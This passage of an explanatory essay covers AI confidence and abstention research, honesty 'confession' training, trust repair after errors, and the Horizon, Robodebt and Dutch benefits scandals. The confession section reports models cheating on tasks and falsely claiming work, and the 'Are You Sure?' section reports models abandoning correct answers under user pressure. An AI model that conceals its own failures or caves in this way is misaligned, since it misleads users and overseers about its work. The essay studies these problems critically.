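Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few special tests for false answers won't solve the problem as long as the best-known tests reward guessing. They want those tests to be scored differently. This would remove an incentive to guess, but their argument doesn't show how much less models would guess. A model would also have to abstain at different levels of confidence for different users, because a bad suggestion does no harm to someone brainstorming names for a shop, while a wrong answer could seriously harm someone checking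 a drug dose.

### Do models act on their own confidence?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer does not make it cautious. They gave ten models questions to answer or skip, with penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100 points, and asked the models how confident they were. A model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident when the penalty is 10 points, and at least 99% confident when it is 100. But the models kept answering nearly every question as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence barely changed.

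The table shows results for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. In the last column, Wang and colleagues applied the threshold themselves, using the confidence each model stated. They scaled the scores so that they can be compared across penalties. A model that skipped every question would score 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score when the threshold decides |
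|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | −0.84 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85% | −0.80 | −0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning mode | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 88% | −0.86 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning mode | 94% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

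GPT-5 nano is the clearest case of a model failing to use its stated confidence. It was only 51% confident on average, but its decisions matched the threshold rule 19% of the time. Wang and colleagues also explicitly told models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, but this changed almost nothing.

They conclude that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it. On this test, the models' stated confidence was also far too high. Even when the threshold was used to decide whether to answer, all ten models scored below zero, some only slightly, so each would have done better by skipping every question. GPT-4.1 mini had an expected calibration error of 84 points, so acting on its stated confidence would still have produced many wrong answers.

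Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They had GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option, which is often available directly from a language model's output, and asked separately for a stated confidence. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second about ten times as strongly as alternatives such as the question's topic and wording.

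Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence caused the abstentions by changing it directly. They compared the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B on questions where it had high and low confidence, then added the difference to its activity while it worked on new questions. The model abstained less often when they added the difference and more often when they subtracted it. Models also changed how often they abstained when told to abstain below a given level of confidence.

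The results may conflict with Wang and colleagues' partly because the instructions differed. Kumaran and colleagues either urged the models to be careful or gave them the confidence threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues mostly gave them a penalty and left them to work out the threshold. The choice of models matters too. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, which is the behaviour Wang and colleagues describe.

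Zong and colleagues' results also suggest that models don't use penalties to calculate whether they should answer. Their full prompt asks for a confidence score, announces 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", and adds principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. With these payoffs, a model should answer only if it is at least 70% sure. When they raised the penalty from 1 to 100 in a version without the principles, GPT-5 mini gave wrong answers at about the same rate (42–43% of the questions it answered). Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points had more effect, and the rate of wrong answers fell to 29%. To maximise its score, the model should then have abstained every time, since abstaining was worth 40 times as much as a right answer, but it still answered about two-thirds of the questions it could get right.

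The full prompt helped GPT-5 mini choose which questions to skip. The model withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and kept 81% of those that would have been right. The full prompt also improved the choices of Llama 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, although about half of the answers Llama still gave were wrong. Simply permitting "I don't know" worked much less predictably. It cut the share of questions answered to 29% for GPT-5 mini and 0.2% for Llama 3 8B.

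A company that uses a language model can ask it for a confidence score and have ordinary software withhold every answer below a threshold, rather than let the model decide whether to answer. With GPT-5 mini, 32% of the answers let through this way were wrong, compared with 36% when Zong and colleagues' prompt let through the same number. The company should set the threshold by testing the model on cases with known answers, because a model that reports 90% confidence may be right only half the time.

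### What stated confidence tracks

A confidence threshold is only as reliable as the confidence estimates it uses. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and state their confidence, then showed each model its answer and asked it to choose between giving that answer to a user and saying "I don't know". The models were Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B, plus four that reason at length before answering (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen3 235B in its reasoning mode).

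In all eight models, stated confidence generally predicted this later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The average difference was 0.16 on the area-under-the-curve scale, where 0.5 is chance. Among the models that didn't reason at length, stated confidence scored only 0.51 to 0.68 at separating right from wrong answers, while the probability of the chosen option scored 0.62 to 0.80.

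The difference alone doesn't prove much, because if a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is low, stated confidence will predict abstention well even if it is only a rough estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain. What remained still predicted whether the model would abstain (with a median score of 0.64), but was no better than chance at predicting whether the answer was right (0.49). So a model's stated confidence partly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer, for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

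The signal still has some value, since models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones in every test, by 3 to 26 percentage points. Option probabilities are a poorer guide for models that reason at length, because much of their uncertainty arises before the final answer. Stated confidence did better in four of the seven comparisons where Kumaran could measure both, and it is the only measure available to users of many commercial systems.

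Most of the models in these studies are small or more than a year old, so the largest recent systems may state their confidence more accurately or abstain more sensibly. But the reasoning models in Kumaran's study showed about the same difference as the simpler ones, so longer reasoning alone doesn't seem to remove it.

### Do people use the warning well?

People follow confident advice more than hesitant advice, so a confidence signal should help them if it is accurate and hurt them if it is misleading. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw an AI's suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right half the time, about twice as often as people in an earlier pilot study.

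In a study by Fregosi and colleagues, an AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, but by only 2 points when it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. They call these cases calibrated and miscalibrated, respectively, but they varied something closer to discrimination. A well-calibrated system that states 90% confidence will still be wrong one time in ten, and this study would count each of those errors as miscalibrated.

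Fregosi and colleagues also report that both miscalibration and high confidence increased automation bias. These are the same finding, because automation bias here concerns only wrong advice, and wrong advice in this study is miscalibrated exactly when its confidence is high. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to the confidence label, and the benefit of accurate labels follows from that. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of the 18-point difference could come from the puzzles themselves.

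Participants rated confident advice as more useful than hesitant advice (2.5 against 1.9 on a four-point scale). Whether the confidence was justified made much less difference (2.2 against 2.1). A company that adjusts its chatbot to please users may therefore make it overconfident, for much the same reason that tests that score only accuracy do.

People rarely notice a poorly calibrated system by themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After practice tasks, only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem, while most thought its confidence was about right.

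Participants followed the AI's advice more often when it expressed more confidence, although it was equally accurate throughout. They adopted its advice 40% of the time when it was underconfident, 57% when it was well calibrated and 70% when it was overconfident. The well-calibrated AI improved their accuracy by 12 percentage points, and the other two by about 7.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them feedback on each practice task and on the AI's overall performance. About three-quarters now recognised the problem, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Those with the overconfident AI followed fewer of its wrong suggestions but also rejected more of its right ones.

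Some loss of trust in an overconfident AI is reasonable, since someone who believed its 80% should lower her estimate to 70%. People who learned that an AI was underconfident should have raised their estimates from 60% to 70%, but their average rating of trust in its predictions fell from 5.0 to 4.4. They seem to have treated a fault in its confidence scores as evidence that its answers were bad too. A designer who finds that a system is underconfident by 10 points would probably do better to correct the scores than to warn users about them.

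Chatbots usually express doubt in words, and the wording can change how users respond. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. Such hedges can help only if they appear mainly on doubtful answers, because users can't tell which answers to check if every answer has the same disclaimer.

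### Rewarding a confession

Warnings given in advance can't cover every failure, because a model may take a shortcut, ignore an instruction or claim to have done work that it hasn't. Training can encourage it to hide these failures. If the grader can't see that a model skipped a step, a false claim to have done it earns the same reward as a true one.

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions that applied, assesses whether its answer followed each one, and notes any doubts. During training, a grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model confesses lowers the reward for its main answer. A model that cheats on a task can therefore earn one reward for cheating and another for reporting it. The researchers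 hope that telling the truth in the confession will be easier than making up a consistent cover story.

Joglekar and colleagues tested the method in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour, including false factual claims, disobeyed instructions and cheating on tasks. The model often confessed to what its main answer had hidden, and training modestly improved its honesty. OpenAI reports that, on average across the tests, the model misbehaved without confessing 4.4% of the time.

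That figure is a share of all cases, not just those in which the model misbehaved, so it is less reassuring than it may look. If a model misbehaves in half of all cases, a rate of 4.4% means that it hides about one violation in eleven, but if it misbehaves in one case in ten, it hides 44% of its violations. The tests were meant to provoke misbehaviour, so the share of violations hidden in them may well have been small, but one can't assume that the 4.4% rate holds in ordinary use.

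Confessions also miss errors that the model doesn't recognise. A model that has learned a wrong birthday can honestly report that it answered as well as it could, so its confession won't reveal the mistake. This makes the method weakest where users need it most. Confessions are better at revealing broken rules and skipped steps, where the evidence is in the model's own work. A clerk could learn from a confession that a program never opened the second page of a claim, but she would need another source to find out that it misread the first.

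A confession also does not undo what the model has done. Joglekar and colleagues suggest using confessions to monitor models, discard bad answers or alert users. These uses help more with a draft letter than with a payment that has already gone out. Heavy use could also weaken the model's incentive to be honest. If a developer later trained a model to avoid answers that led to confessions, the model could learn either to behave better or to confess less, and confessing less might be easier to learn.

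### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents on how their models should behave, including how they should handle uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Under the Spec, a model should express doubt when this would change what the user does, and take more care where an error would do more harm.

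Kalai and colleagues also rank no answer above a wrong one, but the ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should abstain. That depends on how much worse each outcome is than the next. If a right answer earns 1 point and no answer earns 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure if a wrong answer loses 1 point, and only when it is more than 99% sure if a wrong answer loses 99. The ranking is the same in both cases. The Model Spec leaves the decision to the model's judgement of the stakes, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that models may not adjust much even when someone states the stakes in numbers.

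In its constitution for its Claude models (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to have calibrated uncertainty and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. This makes too much hedging a fault in itself, whereas the Model Spec ranks a hedged answer below an unhedged one when the answer is right and above it when the answer is wrong. In practice the two approaches should often lead to the same answer, because saying "probably" about an almost certain claim also misinforms the user.

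The constitution asks Claude to take ownership of its mistakes and care about their consequences, but without excessive anxiety or perfectionism. Its standards for professional work include honesty about what Claude did and didn't do and about any mistakes it made. The Model Spec's honesty rules forbid deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding of the truth, so a model that found an error in an earlier answer and did not disclose it would break them.

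These documents describe what the companies want and are weak evidence of what the models do. If a model reliably followed OpenAI's rules on honesty, its main answer would already contain everything a confession is supposed to reveal.

### Can an apology restore too much trust?

Once people know about an error, an apology can affect whether they use the system again. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed participants a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. Apologising restored more trust than denial when the accusation was of incompetence, while denial worked better when it was of dishonesty. Most machine errors look more like incompetence, so this research on apologies between people suggests that an apology from a machine should help.

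Apologies from machines have had mixed success in repairing trust. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. Denials worked worst and the other responses did about equally well, but none fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Timing can also matter. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner studied a simulated evacuation led by a robot that had earlier guided people badly. An apology or promise had little effect right after the mistake, but persuaded more people to follow the robot when it was given as they were deciding whether to do so.

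Researchers usually count restored trust as a success in experiments like these. But a robot that still guides people badly shouldn't regain their trust, especially in a fire. Lee and See's advice to design for appropriate trust applies here too, and an apology alone doesn't show whether the system will do better next time.

The most direct evidence that explaining a machine's mistakes can restore too much trust comes from *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003). Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs, with help from an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, the students distrusted it even when it was reliable. Telling them why it might make mistakes increased both their trust and their reliance, even when the aid did not deserve it.

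An apology can also regain some trust by leaving out what people need to know. In *Lying About Lying* (Rogers, Webber and Howard, 2023), people drove a simulated car to hospital in an emergency while a robotic assistant falsely warned them of police ahead. The assistant then responded in different ways. None of the responses fully restored trust, but a bare "I'm sorry" restored more than apologies that admitted the deception. This was a lie and not a mistake, so the result may not carry over to ordinary errors. But choosing an apology by how much trust it restores is still risky, because here it would have meant choosing the least informative one.

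Chatbots may also apologise when they were right. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues challenged the answers of ten language models. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and became less accurate as a result. Those models are now old, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have documents instructing newer ones not to give in to users merely to please them. But the example shows why a chatbot's admission of an error is not always evidence that it made one. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and, when challenged, withdraws 90% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones. In 100 challenges it withdraws 18 wrong answers and 32 right ones, so nearly two-thirds of its withdrawals are mistakes.

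An explanation should change people's trust when it tells them something about future errors. Suppose a route planner gives bad directions on 10% of trips, and half of these errors occur because its list of closed roads is out of date. The planner apologises and explains the problem. If its makers then update the list, the error rate falls to 5% and users should trust it more. If they don't, users should trust it no more overall than before, but the explanation can still help them because they now know to check for closures.

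A good experiment on apologies would use at least two systems, one that improves after its mistake and one that doesn't, and have both apologise in the same words. If people return to both equally, the apology has restored trust whether or not the system deserves it. The same experiment could also compare a bare apology with one that includes the cause of the mistake and whether it has been fixed, and measure which helps people tell the two systems apart.

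## What happens when an institution insists its computer is right?

In Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, public bodies demanded money from people on the basis of a computer's output and left them to show that they didn't owe it. Officials in all three countries carried on for years despite warnings. Faulty software was the main technical problem only in Britain. The Australian program did what officials had designed it to do, and much of the harm in the Netherlands came from a harsh rule about repayment.

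### The Post Office and Horizon

Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run local branches of the Post Office, which the British government owns. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system that Fujitsu supplied. At the end of each accounting period, a sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock in her branch and compared them with Horizon's totals. If Horizon showed £50,000 and she had £44,000, the shortfall was £6,000. Most contracts made her liable only for losses that she or her staff had caused, but the Post Office usually demanded the money whatever the cause.

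A sub-postmaster who disputed a shortfall still had to declare her accounts before she could keep trading. Some paid from their savings. Others declared cash they didn't have, which let the Post Office prosecute them for false accounting even if it couldn't prove theft. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, saw a shortfall double while she followed the helpline's instructions. She pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge, and the Court of Appeal did not quash her conviction until 2021.

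Bugs could create shortfalls that sub-postmasters had no way to trace. In 2015, the screen froze at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, during an £8,000 cash transfer. The sub-postmaster pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors. Its engineers could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

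In notes from a 2010 meeting, Post Office and Fujitsu staff described a bug in the Horizon accounting system that had corrupted the accounts of dozens of branches, and worried that publicity might affect court cases over Horizon's figures. That autumn, a jury convicted Seema Misra, a pregnant sub-postmaster, of stealing about £75,000. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for records of Horizon's faults, but nobody told them or the jury about this bug.

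Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at over 900. The Post Office brought most of them itself. Solicitors Journal's *reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that the Post Office secured over 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015.

A system's overall reliability is a poor guide to whether it is right in the cases that end up in court, yet the Post Office defended Horizon by pointing to the millions of transactions it handled correctly. Suppose 10,000 branches each close their accounts 12 times a year, a bug creates a false shortfall once in every 2,000 closures, and theft creates 40 real shortfalls. The software is correct for 99.95% of closures, but 60 of the 100 shortfalls are false. Medical screening has the same base-rate problem.

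In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser, ruling on a claim by 555 sub-postmasters, found that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust and that bugs had repeatedly caused false shortfalls. He compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the costs of bringing the case. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and held that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made the prosecutions an affront to justice.

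### Who has to prove that a computer worked?

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales could not use a statement in a computer-produced document as evidence unless they met the conditions in section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. They had to show there were no reasonable grounds to think that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

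The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. The Post Office supported the change. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant can show that the software may not have been working, whoever relies on the evidence must prove that it was.

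In principle, a defendant only has to raise a doubt. The Law Commission didn't expect that to be too difficult. The barrister Stephen Mason, in *Evidence from computers*, argues that repeal has in practice reversed the burden of proof. An innocent sub-postmaster could point to a shortfall she couldn't explain, but a thief could claim the same. The evidence that would have distinguished them was in Fujitsu's error log and the Post Office's files.

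Lee Castleton had called the helpline dozens of times about his shortfalls before the Post Office sued him. He had no lawyer at the trial in 2007, and the judge held that he had to show that the accounts he had signed were wrong. He lost, and legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

It is harder to say how many of the convictions would have failed without the presumption. Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024) reports that prosecutors apparently didn't invoke it in the Horizon cases, but Solicitors Journal describes it as central to them. Both could be partly right, because a presumption can discourage a defence even if nobody mentions it in court. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty, so no court tested the evidence against them. Judges' attitudes also mattered. In a parliamentary speech reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament,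 a peer describes a judge who dismissed a woman's argument that the computer was wrong without considering it.

The government has put more of the blame on concealment. In its press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice attributes the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence, and adds that changing the presumption would not stop people from misleading a court. This is a fair point, because the prosecution in Misra's trial did call a Fujitsu engineer, who defended the system, and the same testimony might have satisfied section 69.

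The Post Office's earlier accounting software, Capture, is further evidence that section 69 was not enough. Sub-postmasters used Capture in the 1990s, when the section was still in force, and the Post Office prosecuted some of them over shortfalls. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, has sent two Capture convictions to the Court of Appeal. Flinders, in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reports that the Post Office was still opposing the appeals in June 2026. Its chairman said it was unclear how far the prosecutions had relied on Capture and that there seemed to be other evidence. The government's advisory board on Horizon compensation replied that this was neither balanced nor persuasive, and that the Post Office had a blatant conflict of interest.

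A rule requiring proof that the system worked would probably help most when the operator is careless but honest, because someone would have to look at the error log before signing a statement that it did. If the operator is willing to hide the log, defendants need a right to see it.

### The case for the presumption, and the attempt to remove it

The main argument for the presumption is that prosecutors use computer evidence in a huge number of cases where nobody doubts it. If they had to prove that every phone, camera and database was working, trials would take longer and some guilty people would be acquitted on technicalities. Section 69 dates from 1984, and if Parliament revived it today, courts might apply it to text messages and social media posts. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, considers both the old section and the presumption outdated.

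In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice issued a call for evidence on a narrower reform, which would cover evidence that software generates, such as the output of accounting programs or automated fraud detection, and exclude evidence that a device merely records, such as messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts. The distinction is sensible, though the breathalyser is an odd example because it calculates its result. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, wanted the reform to go further. Its president told Computer Weekly that such systems should be regularly reviewed and their technical standards and performance disclosed, in civil cases as well as criminal ones.

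After the consultation closed in April 2025, members of the House of Lords tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. Their first version, in February 2026, would have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that the hardware and software they relied on were reliable. A month later they proposed a weaker requirement, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Courts could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This largely answers the argument about cost, because prosecutors would have to prove reliability only when someone reasonably challenged the evidence.

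Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, used a letter from the minister to argue that stricter rules are workable. According to the letter, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. He noted that criminal courts in those countries still function. The Conservative spokesman, Lord Keen, also supported removing the presumption and complained that the government had had long enough to consider it. Baroness Kidron asked how someone can dispute a system's output without proper access to the system, a question that none of the proposed wording fully answers.

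The minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, and the amendment's supporters withdrew it. The Bill became law that spring. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that the committee, which writes those rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working, and approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers. The drafts would not abolish the presumption, because they concern compliance with existing law on business records and on machine output that depends on information a person has entered. The committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October and left the rules on hearsay evidence unchanged. A defendant in England or Wales therefore still has to produce some evidence that a computer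 may have failed before anyone must prove that it worked.

Getting that evidence may soon depend on another machine. In July 2026 the government accepted a proposal to let police use AI to review the material that prosecutors may have to disclose. An average fraud case contains over 4 million documents, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, so some automation is hard to avoid. But Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* points out that a program that searches for words like "fraud" could miss an innocuous-looking email that helps the defence. A defendant challenging one system's output might then also have to show that a second system wrongly marked the relevant records as irrelevant.

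### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, ran from 2015 to 2019. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually showed only a total for a longer period, often a year. The program spread that total evenly over the period and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If they didn't explain the difference, the program used the average to calculate a debt.

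Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. She correctly reports no income during that time. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the program calculates that the government overpaid her by A$450 in each of her 13 fortnights on the benefit. She receives a demand for A$5,850 although she owes nothing.

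Testing the software behind Australia's Robodebt scheme against its specification would have found no fault. Officials had previously checked many income discrepancies with employers, but Robodebt left welfare recipients to find payslips or bank statements that could be years old. The government claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people under the scheme. A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme was unfair and illegal, and that officials had misled the cabinet about the need to change the law.

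The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and checked parents' claims later. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which claims its staff should examine by hand. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the country's data protection regulator later found discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who examined the claims were not told why the model had given a claim a high score. Many of the families came under suspicion through fraud investigations into childcare agencies instead.

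Once an official had found a problem, the repayment rule caused most of the financial harm. Suppose a year's childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered 90% of the cost, and a mother could document only €800 of the €1,000 she had to pay herself. A proportionate rule would recognise costs of €9,800 and ask her to repay €180. The tax authority instead demanded the full €9,000, 50 times as much, which would have been unreasonable even if the risk model had been perfectly accurate.

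| | Horizon | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people had to prove | That something other than theft or carelessness caused a shortfall | What they had earned in each fortnight, sometimes years earlier | That they had paid their full share of childcare costs |
| An early internal warning | In 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that its expert witness had failed to disclose known bugs | In 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law | In 2017, a lawyer at the tax authority advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents |
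| What forced a change | The 2019 High Court judgment | A 2019 test case, in which the government conceded that a debt was invalid | Press and parliamentary pressure, and a 2019 ruling by the highest administrative court, which had previously upheld the repayment rule |
| Redress | A 2024 Act that quashed convictions, and over £1 billion in compensation | Refunds of over A$700 million, a A$112 million settlement in 2021 and another A$475 million agreed in 2025 | At least €30,000 for each parent the government recognises as a victim |

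These failures needed different remedies. Better testing and a public list of known bugs would have helped the sub-postmasters. Robodebt needed a lawyer with the power to block it before it started. The Dutch model needed an audit for discrimination, and the repayment rule needed a judge or legislator to change it. All three institutions also held back or disregarded legal advice that would have helped the people they were pursuing. Blaming "the algorithm" for all of this makes it easier for the people who set the policy or held back the advice to escape responsibility.

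### What makes a decision contestable?

Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a machine decision and have it reversed. She first has to know about the decision. Some Australians first heard of their debts when a debt collector called, because the department had written to an old address. Deanna Amato, who brought the 2019 test case, found out when the government took her tax refund.

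The person who receives the letter also needs reasons specific enough to check. She can't check a statement like "Our records show a discrepancy." If the agency explains that it divided her yearly income by 26, she can see at once that this is wrong for someone who worked only half the year. Dutch parents often couldn't find out which document was missing.

Reasons are of limited use without the records behind them. A sub-postmaster needed a log of every transaction and correction in her branch's accounts, including any made by Fujitsu, and a list of the bugs that had affected other branches. Some Dutch parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out.

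The institution should also pause enforcement while she makes her case. A family that has lost its benefits and owes tens of thousands of euros may be unable to pay a lawyer or even keep its home. Pausing is fairly cheap for the institution. Delaying collection of a £2,000 debt by six months costs £40 at an annual interest rate of 4%, plus the risk that the debtor becomes unable to pay. Pausing costs more when the decision stops payments on a fraudulent claim, so an agency might continue part of the payments while it investigates.

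Finally, someone must be able to reverse the decision. That person needs the authority to overrule the system and the time to read the file rather than just look at the same screen again, since officials are as prone to automation bias as anyone else. The reviewer should preferably work for a different body. The Post Office investigated the shortfalls, claimed the money and brought the prosecutions, so at each stage it had reasons to believe its own system.

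### Rights to an explanation in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

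The word "solely" left a large gap. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan. It argued that only the lenders made decisions. A lender could say that an employee had made the decision and that it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. People therefore don't necessarily lose their rights when an employee nominally makes the final decision.

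In February 2025, the court considered what an explanation must contain, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but saying how different data would have changed the result could help. If a company claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer can see.

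Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if a person made the final decision. It doesn't include a right to have the decision reversed. Because it depends on the Act's category of high-risk systems, it will probably have little effect before the postponed rules on hiring, credit and benefits apply in December 2027.

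Even if Article 86 worked fully, it would not have covered Horizon or Robodebt, two of the three scandals. The Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules people wrote, however much harm those rules do. Horizon was accounting software, and Robodebt calculated debts using simple arithmetic. A wrong figure affects a person the same way whether it came from a neural network or a spreadsheet, so a law on contesting decisions would do better to depend on the decision's effect than on the technology behind it.

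### Why appeals leave most errors in place

Even good appeal rights correct few errors if few people use them. Suppose a system makes a million decisions and 1% are wrong, which harms 10,000 people. If 5% of them appeal successfully, the institution corrects 500 decisions. Doubling the share who succeed would correct another 500, while halving the error rate would prevent 5,000 errors without those people having to appeal.

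Counting appeals also makes a system look better than it is. An official could truthfully report that only 500 decisions in a million, or 0.05%, had been overturned, when the true error rate is 20 times as high. The people who most need help may be the ones who don't appeal, because they are ill, can't read the letter easily or assume the computer must be right.

When an appeal succeeds, an institution can correct many more errors by looking for other people affected by the same mistake. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 errors have a single cause. If one appeal reveals it and the institution reopens every case with that cause, it corrects all 6,000. If 5% of the other 4,000 people appeal successfully, 3,800 errors remain instead of 9,500. This requires someone to record why each appeal succeeded, much as incident-reporting systems record the causes of accidents.

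Australian officials had the chance to do this early on. In 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals found that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The government accepted those losses without appealing, so no court ruled on the method. Officials kept using averaging against other people for more than two years.

The sub-postmasters' cases show how slow it can be to correct convictions one by one, even after a court has exposed the cause. By January 2024, four years after Fraser's judgment, the courts had overturned only 93 of the more than 900 convictions. Some sub-postmasters had died, and others wanted nothing more to do with the courts. That May, Parliament passed a single Act quashing most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, accepting that this would probably clear a few people who really had stolen.

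## How can a society learn from machine failures?

Correcting one person's case protects other people only if someone records what went wrong and tells those who can fix it. Aviation has done this systematically for half a century, including for aircraft that rely heavily on automatic controls and warnings. AI companies and their regulators could copy some of its methods, but others work only because of how aviation is organised.

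### How one crew's mistake reaches the others

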